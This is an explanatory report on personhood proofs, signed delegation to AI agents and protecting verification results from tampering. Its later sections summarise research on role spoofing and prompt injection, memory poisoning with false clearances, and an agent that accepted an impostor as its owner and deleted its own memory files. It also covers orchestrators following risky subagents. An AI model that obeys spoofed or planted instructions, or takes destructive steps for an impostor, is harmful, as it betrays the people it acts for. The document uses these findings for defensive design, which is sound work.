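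Vouching can replace missing documents without necessarily weakening the one-per-person limit. The World Bank counted at least 60 countries with some alternative for people who lack the usual papers. In India, Aadhaar lets an approved "introducer" vouch for such a person, whose fingerprints and irises still go through the duplicate check. An introducer could lie about the person's name, but that person would still get only one number. However, only about 0.03% of Aadhaar holders had enrolled through an introducer, according to figures released in 2015 under India's freedom-of-information law. Nearly everyone else already had some other ID, so the scheme had done little for people with no papers.

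Vouching is riskier when it also replaces the duplicate check. If a scanner can read neither a person's fingers nor her eyes, the issuer has to make an exception, and it can't recognise her biometrically if she returns under another name. Refusing all exceptions would exclude disabled people whom the scanner can't read, so the issuer might cap the number that each office can grant and have a second official review them. Credentials for children raise a similar problem, because a parent who manages credentials for four children can act as five people unless each child's credential shows that its holder is a minor and services that count adults reject it.

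In-person help deals with other barriers. Mobile enrolment teams can visit villages and care homes, and a card with a chip can hold the secret for someone who has no smartphone. A company can also let customers without a proof speak to its staff by phone or at a branch. Someone who visits a branch is certainly human, but staff who see hundreds of strangers will not remember whether one of them came last month under another name. A phone call doesn't even show that the caller is human, because the voice could be cloned, and fraudsters will call if the staff are easier to persuade than the agent.

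Appeals are for people whom the system has wrongly rejected or locked out. A reviewer who believes every plausible story will give second credentials to patient cheats, but demanding strong documents will lead the reviewer to reject people who never had any. Allowing limited access during the appeal would reduce the harm of a wrong decision either way. For example, a shop could let the person buy one item while it investigates. The appeal must also be open to people without a credential, so it can't go through an agent that requires one.

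## What does the proof mean when a person delegates to an AI agent?

Suppose Ana's AI assistant handles her household bills and asks her bank's agent to pay her builder. No human is in the conversation, and an honest assistant would say so. The bank's agent needs to know whether the assistant is acting for a real person and what that person has allowed it to do.

A person delegates to an agent by signing an authorisation for it to act within stated limits. Delegation can also expose an agent whose user does not exist, because an invented user has no enrolled key to sign with.

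### How a signed delegation works

Ana's phone holds the key that the bank registered for her, and the assistant's software creates a key of its own. Her phone then writes a statement $D$ containing:

- the assistant's public key
- the scope, here paying this builder from her current account
- a spending limit $L$ of 3,000 dollars
- an expiry date
- a serial number, so that she can cancel it

The phone signs the statement, giving $\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{Ana}}(D)$, and passes it to the assistant. The assistant never receives Ana's own key. If it did, the bank could not tell them apart, and Ana could dismiss the assistant only by replacing the key everywhere she used it.

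When the assistant wants to pay an invoice, the bank sends it a fresh random number $n$. The assistant signs $n$, the request $r$ and a hash of the delegation:

$\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{assistant}}(n, r, H(D))$.

The bank's software can then check that Ana's key signed $D$, that $D$ has neither expired nor appeared on the list of cancelled serial numbers, and that the key named in $D$ signed this request. It also compares the request with the scope, and adds the new amount $x$ to the assistant's earlier payments:

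$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_j + x \le L$.

The last check works because every payment passes through one bank. If Ana instead let the assistant spend up to 500 dollars at online shops, each shop would see only its own sales. Twenty shops could each accept 500 dollars in good faith, and she would owe 10,000. A company that sees all the spending, such as her card issuer, has to enforce the total limit.

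Copying makes this worse. *AI Identity*, the April 2026 survey of agent-identity standards, points out that anyone can duplicate an agent's software or keys, and the copies will be cryptographically identical. Two copies of Ana's assistant would both pass the bank's checks, so the limit has to apply to the delegation, not to each running program.

The delegation also doesn't show which model is using the assistant's key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and to measurements of its behaviour, so that a recipient could notice if someone had swapped the model. Its formal definitions also sensibly place humans and AI agents in non-overlapping sets. But a signature cannot show which set the signer belongs to, so if Ana gave the assistant her own key instead, its requests would look as if they came from a human.

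A site that doesn't need to know Ana's name could accept a delegation backed by her personhood credential. Her phone would compute her nullifier for that site and tie the zero-knowledge proof to $D$. All her assistants would then share one pseudonym there, so the site could count them as one person. But computing the nullifier requires her secret, so her phone has to help whenever an assistant visits a new site. Giving the assistant one fixed identifier for every site would avoid this, but it would also let the sites link their records about her.

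### AgentKit and World ID for Agents

*Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) reports that World launched AgentKit in March 2026, a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents. According to Emelia's *World AgentKit Explained*, a developer registers the agent's wallet (here, a signing key with a blockchain address) by running a command with that address and confirming in World's app. The tool then records the registration in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart* says that any wallet that can sign messages will work, but the owner must have verified at an Orb.

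*Human-Verified Agent Email* (Pico, 2026) describes how an email service for agents carries out the check. The service confirms that the agent's signed message is recent, nobody has used its random number before and the signature is valid. It then looks up the wallet in the registry, gets an anonymous identifier for the human behind it and checks how many free emails that human has already used.

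A service can therefore count one person's agents together. According to AlexaBlockchain, World's developer documents say that a service can count each person's use of each endpoint (a specific function of the service), so agents with the same owner share one allowance. If a site offered each person three free searches, Ana would get three in total whether she sent one assistant or fifty.

Ana would probably lose some unlinkability. If the registry gives every service the same identifier for her, that identifier would connect her assistants across services, even if each assistant had its own wallet.

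World's chief product officer compared this delegation to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*, but the registration establishes less. A power of attorney names the person who grants it and usually sets out what the attorney may do, whereas the registration shows only that some unique person is behind the wallet. A service can block that person for bad behaviour, but it can't tell from the registration whether they wanted a particular purchase. An ordinary power of attorney also ends when the person who granted it dies, while a registered wallet would go on signing.

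A registered wallet does not show whether a person or a program is acting, either. Its proof suggests an agent, because that is what people register wallets for, but the owner could sign a message with the same key. A person could also let a program use an ordinary World ID without mentioning AgentKit. Since the owner confirms only at registration, they could sell the wallet's key afterwards, which is easier than selling a credential that requires a check of their face. Because the count is shared, the buyer would get only one person's allowance per wallet owner, which still limits the damage.

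Each service decides how to treat a proof. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, provides a "Verified" browser to an agent that pays and has a valid proof. If the agent pays but its proof is missing or invalid, Browserbase still provides a standard browser. This is the third policy from the previous section, and it suits a service whose main concern is abuse.

Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World later widened access to AgentKit. World has since announced a successor, World ID for Agents. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World presented three identity tools for banks, which combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. In a post on 2 October, World discussed how people might delegate their proofs to agents. It argued that rate limits and purchase limits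 are more useful if sites apply them per person, because the number of agents could grow without limit while the number of humans could not. It also warned that sites may block agents that cannot show a person is behind them, and gave the example of Amazon, which blocked an agent called Muse soon after its launch. The post used OpenAI's "dots" as an example of an agent, but EconoTimes notes that World announced no partnership with OpenAI.

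World's argument is convincing as far as limits go, but a bank also has to know that the person behind the assistant is Ana.

### Other ways to identify an agent

*AI Identity* cites an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords programs use with one another. If ten agents share a key, the recipient of a request cannot tell which agent made it, let alone who asked for it.

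The most familiar standard for delegation is OAuth, which people use when they let one app read their calendar in another. The app sends the user to the calendar service, the user agrees, and the app receives a token for limited access. OAuth assumes a person is present to agree and the permission passes from one app to one service. But an assistant may act hours after its user last looked at a screen, and some developers work around this by letting the assistant reuse the user's own token. The service then cannot detect that software is acting.

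"On-behalf-of" tokens fix this by naming the user and the agent in separate fields. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It extends OAuth and its companion standard for logging in, OpenID Connect, with one token that identifies the user, another that describes the agent, and a delegation token that connects the two and sets the limits. The paper also proposes translating a user's plain-language instructions into rules a computer can enforce. "Pay my builder" is clear to Ana, but the rules need to specify which account belongs to the builder and whether a deposit for next year's work counts.

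Workload identity verifies which program is making a request. Under a standard called SPIFFE, software inspects a running program, for example by checking which approved package it came from, and then issues it a short-lived certificate. If the certificate belongs to a bank's payments program, the recipient can be fairly sure that this program is calling and not an intruder on the same computer, but the certificate doesn't show whether a customer asked for the payment.

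| What the agent presents | What a valid check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A workload certificate | An approved program is running | Whether any person asked for this |
| The user's own OAuth token | The user once gave access | Whether the user or an agent is acting |
| An on-behalf-of token | Which user and which agent | Who else the agent has passed work to |
| A verifiable credential | What an issuer states about the agent | Whether the agent still fits the description |
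| An AgentKit proof | A unique person registered this wallet | Who that person is and what they allowed |

Verifiable credentials can carry a delegation between organisations that share no login system. The identity company Vouched donated one specification for this to an industry foundation in March 2026, and it is now called KYA-OS, for "Know Your Agent", according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, goes further and binds each agent to its owner in a "dual-identity" credential. The draft's security section was still a placeholder, "TODO Security", when *AI Identity* reviewed it.

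None of these standards copes well with a chain of agents. Suppose Ana's assistant asks a bookkeeping agent to check the invoice, and the bookkeeping agent passes the payment to a third agent. If $S_0$ is what Ana allowed and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the permissions passed down the chain, then each set should fit inside the one before:

$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2$.

*AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every recipient trace such a chain back to the person who started it. Recipients also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. Ana might authorise "pay this builder up to 3,000 dollars" while the third agent's token lists "payments: write", and software cannot reliably determine whether the token's permission stays within the one Ana gave. Until it can, the bank would be safer accepting payment requests only from an agent named in a delegation that Ana signed herself.

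### Finding the owner afterwards

A dishonest operator will not attach a delegation to an agent that harasses people or breaks into computers. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such an agent without its cooperation. The paper's starting point is that the victim sees what the agent does but not who owns it, while the company that hosts the language model knows which account is paying but not what the agent does with the model's answers.

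They illustrate this with the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in an evaluation it was running. Nobody established that OpenAI's agent was responsible until the two investigations were connected.

In their protocol, an authorised body such as a police force or a platform's abuse team places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. An invented reference code is enough if the agent's operator is careless but honest. The body then gives the code and a narrow time window to the model companies, and each company searches its own logs for the code. A match identifies an account, and the company can warn or suspend its owner.

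Somebody trying to avoid detection could destroy the code by rewriting the agent's input before it reaches the model. To catch such people, Chocron and colleagues instead use features of meaning and style, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. The body secretly chooses $k$ features from a longer list, and the model company reports any session that contains at least $m$ of them. The researchers chose features that the agent needs for its task, so removing them should also make the agent perform worse.

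Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with codes when nobody was evading them, and say that the features held up against deliberate rewriting. But their conversation logs were 200,000 synthetic chats from a small model, which may be easier to search than a large company's traffic. Even a tiny error rate would produce false matches in traffic that large. If a million sessions were active in the window and one in 100,000 matched by chance, the list would include ten innocent accounts. The protocol therefore produces candidates for a human to investigate.

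Tracing also works only for models that a company hosts and logs. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no such record. Even for a hosted model, the trace ends at an account, which the operator may have opened with a stolen card.

In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer at the World Foundation says that accountability for agents is extremely hard to reason about without proof of human. Anonymous proof provides one kind of accountability, because a banned person cannot simply register another agent. But a victim who wants their money back needs a name, which World ID is designed to withhold. Anonymous proof and identification by name could complement each other, but combining them would let somebody connect an anonymous proof to an account holder, and users would need to know who could do so and when.

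### What a person's approval proves

Even if the right person signed a delegation and it can be traced to her, the signature is evidence only that she agreed to what she was shown. Ana's key signed $D$, but she read only what her phone displayed. If the screen said "let your assistant manage building costs" and $D$ allowed payments to anyone, the signature is valid even though she never agreed to most of what $D$ permits.

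Ana also signed before the assistant made any decisions. A fraudster might send the assistant a convincing invoice with the builder's name but a different bank account. If the delegation covered "building costs", the payment would be within its scope, even though Ana would have refused it if asked.

One remedy is to ask Ana each time. An existing standard sends a request to the user's phone whenever an agent needs permission, so the user does not have to be at a computer. *AI Identity* concludes that this cannot keep up with the speed at which agents work. If an assistant needed permission 200 times a day and Ana spent ten seconds on each request, she would lose more than half an hour a day and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

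People sometimes approve requests they should refuse. In 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems repeatedly triggered login requests on the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one, giving an approval that was technically genuine.

The wording of the request matters too. An assistant that has mistaken a false invoice for a real one will describe it to Ana as her builder's invoice, and she will approve the payment on that basis. The bank can avoid this by writing the request itself and showing her the payee's account and the amount, much as Secure Payment Confirmation does. Ana would then see the account number, though she might not notice that it is wrong.

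Companies are now building products and standards around such approvals. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents in October 2026. Mastercard has contributed a system called Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and describes it as creating "a shared record of user intent". Such a record would help settle disputes about what a customer approved, but because it records only the approval, a court might still have to decide what the customer intended.

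### When is "human-backed" enough?

Proof that a unique person is behind an agent is enough when the recipient only wants to limit how much each person can take. A concert hall that sells up to four tickets per person can apply that limit whether a fan or the fan's assistant buys them. The same proof is enough to limit free trials or the number of questions each caller may ask a busy agent. The proof is also enough when the recipient needs no penalty harsher than a ban.

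To make a payment, an AI agent needs a delegation from the account holder, with limits the bank can check. For small, regular bills, this may be enough, because the account holder can dispute a wrong payment and the limits cap any loss.

Consent can require understanding as well as permission. A clinic's booking agent can reasonably accept an appointment from Ana's assistant, but it should not accept the assistant's word that she agrees to surgery. Her consent to surgery depends on whether she has understood the risks, and a signature from last month is not evidence that she has.

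Proof that a user exists does not show that she is in the distress her assistant reports. If the assistant reports that Ana has chest pains, the clinic's agent should act on the report, but the clinic should also try to reach her directly, because the assistant may be repeating something she said an hour ago. The bank should be more cautious when an assistant pleads for a fee to be waived because its user is desperate. She may not know that her assistant is describing her that way.

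Some decisions are reserved for a person so that the person will think about them. Many companies require two employees to approve any large payment, so that one can catch the other's mistake. If both employees leave this to their human-backed AI agents, the agents can approve the payment without anyone having read it. To prevent this, the payment system would have to bypass the agents and show each employee the payee and the amount shortly before sending the money.

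## How must a proof reach an agent to be safe from tampering?

After a bank's software checks Ana's proof, it has to pass the result to the agent. If it does so by adding a line such as "identity verified" to the agent's input, anyone who can message the agent could type the same words, and the model may not distinguish their version from the bank's.

A language model reads a single sequence of text fragments called tokens. The bank's instructions, Ana's messages, the agent's notes from earlier sessions and any web page the agent opens all go into that sequence. Software marks where each part begins and labels its role, such as "user" for Ana's messages or "tool" for a web page. The markers are special tokens that outsiders cannot produce, because the software converts any imitation into ordinary text. A model could therefore find the source of a passage by looking back to the last genuine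 marker.

Models do not reliably identify where a text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that they infer the source from how the text sounds. Leading models treated fabricated reasoning as their own, and attacks that exploited this succeeded 60% of the time.

### Role spoofing

Role spoofing means making text from one source look to the model as if it came from another, usually the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) compared how often models carried out a harmful task when the request came from the user and when it came from a fake user message inside a tool result. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the real requests 46.9% of the time and the fake ones 45.2% of the time. Across six models, fake requests worked between 63% and 104% as often as real ones, though the top figure, for Claude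 Opus 5, is within the margin of error of 100%. In a second test, with tasks a user might plausibly request, the fake requests succeeded more than 95% of the time against five of six models.

The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, which real software may not allow. The attack failed against Opus 5 with the test's standard formatting but worked again with another common format, at 83.6% of the rate for real requests.

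Training a model to resist one kind of fake did little to protect it against another. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist text in a user's style and another to resist imitation markers. Each copy identified every new fake of the kind it had trained on, but the copy trained on markers resisted none of the fakes that relied on style. The copy trained on style resisted none of the imitations of Qwen's own markers and 36.2% of the other imitations.

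They then tried to detect the confusion by asking the model who had written a passage. This exposed every fake at first, but when the attacker anticipated the question, detection fell to 25% for Qwen and to zero for Gemma 4 31B. A better method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the model is treating each token as tool output. The surrounding software has access to each token's true source, so it can raise an alarm when the probe's estimate doesn't match.

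The probes detected more than 99% of the fakes that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. However, the test included only about 2,150 clean conversations, so a false alarm rate of one in a thousand could have gone unnoticed. A bank also cannot add a probe to a model that another company runs unless that company gives it access to the model's internal activity. The probes detect only role spoofing, so they don't help when a fraudster writes to the agent as an ordinary user and the model believes their claim to be Ana.

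### Why the model should not do the checking

An agent can also produce a false verification by itself. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim when it came without evidence. The user then asked the models to write questions to test it. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but still said that the answers could show only what the user knew. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a quiz, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although they had no records to check the answers against and another model could have supplied the answers.

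The study reports one outcome per model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The verdict also gave the user no extra access. Replies from Qwen and Mistral stated that it granted no new permissions, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and network addresses. The verdict becomes dangerous if other software copies "verified" into the agent's memory, where a later session may treat it as an established fact.

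An agent's memory can also store an outsider's claim as fact. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), an attacker mentioned in an ordinary-looking note that someone had administrator clearance. The memory software, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract lasting facts, stored the clearance as a fact in ten out of ten attempts in every run. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes a similar attack on the owner's profile. An attacker added a false back-up address to the profile, and the agent then sent the owner's login credentials to that address.

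Weighing each note in an agent's memory by its source works better than weighing it by its wording. In a simulation described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), fifty false notes from a low-trust channel could not overturn a belief that rested on four trusted ones. They always overturned it when the memory relied on the number of notes, the latest note or the most confident phrasing. But the defence needs software that tracks a claim's origin even after the agent has summarised it, and that software was not built for the study.

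A simpler rule for identity is that nothing a user or model writes should change the identity record. Abbas and Xu propose storing each role with its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, in fields that the agent can read but only an outside authentication system can set. Wang and colleagues' proposed "verified anchor" has the same purpose. If nobody has checked the counterpart, the record should be marked "unknown", not "machine".

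### An impostor in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a record. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools. One agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. Ash refused repeated requests for sensitive information about other people from a researcher who was not its owner.

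The researcher then changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to "Chris". Ash noticed because Discord also gives every account a permanent user ID, and the ID had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. It relied on the name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, settings and records of people. The researcher could also rename the agent and reassign administrative access to it.

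As in the Instagram case, proof of humanity would not have helped, but checking the user ID in every session would have. Software that compared the ID with Chris's when the private channel opened would have found a mismatch and withheld the owner's powers, regardless of how Ash identified the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions as a partial remedy. They note that this works only within Discord and that other services may have no stable identifier. The ID would also be open to tampering, because these agents could edit their own instruction files. Anyone who persuaded Ash to change that line could have replaced Chris's ID with their own, so the ID is safer stored where the agent cannot change it.

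Programmers can still get the check wrong when it is moved out of the model. OpenClaw has a list of accounts that may contact the agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, versions before 2026.5.7 compared that list with changeable Discord display names instead of permanent IDs. This ordinary code therefore had the same weakness as Ash. GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports a similar flaw for Slack, a workplace chat service.

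Protecting the settings is difficult too. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* describes how a manipulated model with access to one of the owner's tools could make lasting changes to OpenClaw's security settings. The software blocked the model from changing a list of protected settings, but developers had added new settings without extending the list. The fix lists the settings the model may change and blocks all others.

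Even a correct check at the start of a session can be wrongly applied to messages from someone else. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session, according to OpenClaw's *Access control*. This is convenient for an owner who switches between devices. But if several people can write to the agent, a stranger's message could arrive in a session that the owner has already verified. Two ways to prevent this are to use OpenClaw's setting that separates senders or to check every message.

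### Signing every message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that does this. It runs on a separate computer, for which the agent has no credentials, and decides whether each of the agent's tool calls may go ahead. Each user shares a secret key $k$ with the gateway. To send a message $M$, the user's software calculates

$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(u, s, H(M), n, T)$.

HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can calculate. It covers the user's identifier $u$, the session $s$, a hash of the message, a single-use number $n$ and the time $T$. The gateway recalculates the HMAC and rejects the message if the two values differ. It also rejects the message if it has seen $n$ before or if $T$ falls outside a 300-second window, so a copied message fails, just as a copied proof does.

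A session is tied to the sender of its first verified message, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else. The agent must attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call. The gateway looks up that message's sender and applies the rules for that person. The model may try to act on a web page's claim that the owner has approved something, but the gateway still applies the rules for the verified sender.

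Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos* and ran each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Claude Fable 5 passed all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each passed three. With the gateway in place, none of the attempts reached a tool. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for the model's reply.

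The perfect score proves little by itself, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the rules banned those tools for anyone but the owner. A comparison on nine cases from the same study is more informative. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the requested action blocked four. In the other five, the attacker used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, so rules that ignore identity have to allow it for both or for neither. (Kodathala rebuilt the simpler design and did not run the original system it imitates.)

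The signature does not help when the assistant follows a hidden instruction using the user's own authority. If Ana asks her assistant to read an invoice that contains a fraudster's instruction, her message and signature are both genuine. In a banking test of this kind, the gateway blocked all seven actions that the models attempted on the attacker's behalf, but it did so with a list of approved payees. According to *AI Identity*, authentication establishes who is "on the wire" but not what that party is about to do.

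The gateway also has to be the only route to the tools. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web pages switched on, the model used those and never called the gateway.

### When permission comes from somebody else

An agent sometimes needs consent from a person who is not in the conversation. A lawyer's agent, for example, should not send a client's file to a stranger who writes that the client has agreed. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated such cases with one agent that held private information and another that tried to extract it. They used a language model to improve the attacker's and defender's instructions in turn.

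Their score is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if it takes longer, and zero if it reveals nothing.

| Attacker's approach | Defender's rule | Leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Protect privacy in general | 3.4% |
| Claims that the person has consented | Protect privacy in general | 76.0% |
| Claims that the person has consented | Get explicit consent from the person | 2.5% |
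| Poses as the person and gives consent | Get explicit consent from the person | 42.2% |
| Poses as the person and gives consent | Wait for a reply from the person's authenticated account | 7.1% |

In a small test with a live Outlook account, an agent running on GPT-5.1 accepted the false consent in three of five attempts, even though the impostor wrote from its own account and the sender's address revealed the deception. Zhang and Yang think this deception would never work on a human.

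The last rule worked better with some models than with others. The leak score was zero with GPT-4.1 but 16.1% with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and Qwen3-32B did no better than under the previous rule. These are 2025 models, and newer ones probably follow the rule more closely. Still, the rule was only an instruction to the model, whereas ordinary software can compare a sender's address with the one on file and get the same answer every time.

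Software can withhold a file more easily than it can stop an agent from paraphrasing one it has already read. The lawyer's software should therefore keep the file out of the agent's input until the client's reply arrives. Kodathala's gateway treats passwords in a similar way. The agent refers to a password by name, and the gateway fills in the actual password after authorising the call.

### From challenge to protected field

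Suppose Ana asks her bank's agent to pay her builder $3,000. The bank wants her approval of this payment and, as an extra check, her personhood credential.

| Step | What happens | Who or what the bank must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The model reads Ana's message and prepares a payment. The gateway holds it. | Nobody yet |
| 2. Challenge | The gateway picks a random number $r$ and sends Ana's phone the payee, the amount and $n = H(r, \text{payee}, \text{amount})$. | The gateway |
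| 3. Approval | The phone displays the payee and amount. Ana unlocks it, and it signs $n$ and adds a personhood proof tied to $n$. | The phone's screen and secure hardware, and Ana's attention |
| 4. Check | The verifier checks the signature, the proof, the age of $n$ and that nobody has used it before. | The verifier, the bank's record of Ana's key, and the credential's issuer |
| 5. Protected field | The verifier records who approved which payment, how it checked this and when the approval expires. | The database and the staff who can change it |
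| 6. Reply | The agent receives a read-only copy and tells Ana that her approval has arrived. | Nobody new, since the payment does not depend on the copy |
| 7. Payment | The gateway compares the payment with the protected field and sends the money only if every detail matches. | The gateway, and the absence of any other route to the payment system |

The bank never has to rely on the model to identify Ana. If a fraudster gets the model to prepare a payment to a different account, Ana's phone displays that account. If the model changes the payee after she has approved the payment, the details no longer match in step 7. A message containing the words "identity verified" has no effect on the protected field.

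A planted note may still affect what the agent treats as true, because the copy in step 6 is text in the same stream as everything else. The gateway can stop a payment, but it can't make the agent take a caller's distress seriously if the note has led it to treat the caller as fictional. When no tool call is involved, the bank still depends on the model to treat the genuine copy as true, with filters and role probes to help.

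### Friction, delay and lost keys

Computers do these checks quickly, so most of the burden falls on people. Strict rules can also make an agent unhelpful when nothing sensitive is at stake. In Zhang and Yang's simulation, the agent responded helpfully to harmless chat 93.4% of the time under the original rule and 31.2% under the strictest one. Adding one sentence, an instruction to respond normally to messages unrelated to sensitive information, raised this to 96.2% without increasing the leaks.

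Kodathala's list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The two models tested had completed every task when nobody was attacking them, and with the list they completed 80%. The list would also block Ana's first payment to her builder. The bank could allow new payees after a fresh approval, but this would interrupt Ana again.

Waiting for an authenticated reply can take much longer than any calculation. In Zhang and Yang's simulation, the person whose consent was needed never answered, so the simulation does not show how long honest requests would take. If Ana is on a flight, her payment has to wait. A short time window causes delays too, because a message signed offline may expire before it arrives, and a phone whose clock is ten minutes slow would have every message rejected. If the verifier breaks down, the bank should stop payments rather than let them through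 unchecked, since otherwise an attacker could get past the check by causing a breakdown.

Because the gateway and the user share a key, the gateway could forge the user's messages, so its records do not prove to an outsider, such as a court, who sent them. Public-key signatures, such as those of passkeys, avoid this problem, but Kodathala notes that they take longer and make keys harder to manage.

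With either kind of key, a customer who has lost her phone needs the bank to register a new key, and a thief will ask for the same help. If the agent can replace the key on request, the bank has the same weakness that the Instagram hackers used. The replacement should go through a separate process that the agent can start but not complete, such as a visit to a branch or a waiting period with warnings sent to her old contact details.

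## Which deceptions would still succeed against an agent that checks credentials?

Deception would still be possible even if nobody could forge a proof, the issuer had given each person only one credential, and the agent read the verification result from a field that no message could change. A valid proof leaves several claims unproved, and an agent may respond badly even to the claims that are proved.

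| Deception | What the agent knows | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A verified person gives a false name | A human is there | Which human it is |
| A verified person claims a right they lack | A human is there, perhaps a named one | Whether that person may ask for this |
| A verified person hides why they are asking | Who is asking, and that they are entitled to | What they will do with the answer |
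| A verified person passes on a machine's words | A human answered the challenge | Who or what composed the message |
| Someone blocks a real person's proof | No proof has arrived | Whether a human is there |
| Someone persuades the agent that it is in a test | The proof passed the check | Whether its actions affect anyone |

### Verified people who lie

A man with his own personhood credential can falsely tell a pharmacy's agent that he is the patient named on a prescription, though an identity check would catch him. A nurse who gives her real name but doesn't mention that she left the clinic last month would pass that check, but checking a current staff list would catch her.

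Checking credentials would not stop someone who gives their true identity but hides a harmful motive. Suppose a father asks a school's agent what time his daughter's class gets back from a trip, because he plans to take her abroad without her mother's knowledge. He is who he says he is, and the school lists him as a parent. No issuer can certify what he intends to do, so the school can only limit what its agent tells any parent.

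A valid proof could make such a lie more convincing. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested something similar with AI agents that take advice from one another. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator agent divides a job among four subagents and decides whose advice to follow. The experimenters gave one subagent a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator saw labels stating which model each subagent ran on, how powerful it was, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The experimenters could change a label without changing the model.

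The benchmark has 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them with eight orchestrators and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), in 16 combinations, and obtained 27,826 valid runs. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. With true family labels, it obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks, compared with 74.6% when the labels were reversed. (In the paper's examples, the reversed labels also came with a different set of subagents, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.)

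They then tried three defences. One hid the labels, one attested that the labels were genuine, and one forced a check before the agent changed anything. The table shows "terminal harm", a score another language model gave for the damage left at the end of a run. Higher scores are worse.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
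| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised terminal harm in all three harnesses, though the rise in OpenClaw was too small to mean much. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. The attested label was true, but it gave no information about the goal someone had given the subagent.

Results on the other measures were more mixed. Each harness had eight measures, including missed risks and late checks. Attestation improved 11 of the 24, including six of the eight in Pi. Hiding the labels improved 20, but did not improve terminal harm in two harnesses. All the defence tests used one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3, and the labels named AI models, not humans. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a "verified human" badge would make an agent more gullible, but it gives a reason to test for this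 before relying on one.

Designers can reduce the risk by not showing the model the credential when it doesn't need to see it. The pharmacy's software could compare the caller's identity with the prescription and tell the agent only whether it may discuss that prescription. The agent would then have no credential to treat as evidence for the caller's other claims.

### People who pass on a machine's words

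A job applicant can prove to a recruitment agent that she is human, pass a live face check, and then paste in a chatbot's answers. A spoken interview might not expose her either. In 2015 the psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie had a woman repeat a chatbot's words as she heard them through an earpiece. Most people who talked to her face to face, and had not been told about the arrangement, did not sense anything robotic, even though chatbots were far worse then than they are today.

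The person relaying the words may also be a victim. In a common fraud, a caller, who could be a machine with a synthetic voice, claims to work for a bank's security team and tells a customer that her account is in danger and that she must move her savings to a "safe account". If Ana believes such a caller, she will ask her bank's agent for the transfer, read the payee's details on her phone and approve them. The agent is right about her identity and her authority to move the money, and at that moment she wants to move it. The agent could still ask whether somebody told her to make the transfer, but such callers often coach their victims on what to answer.

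### Blocking a real person's proof

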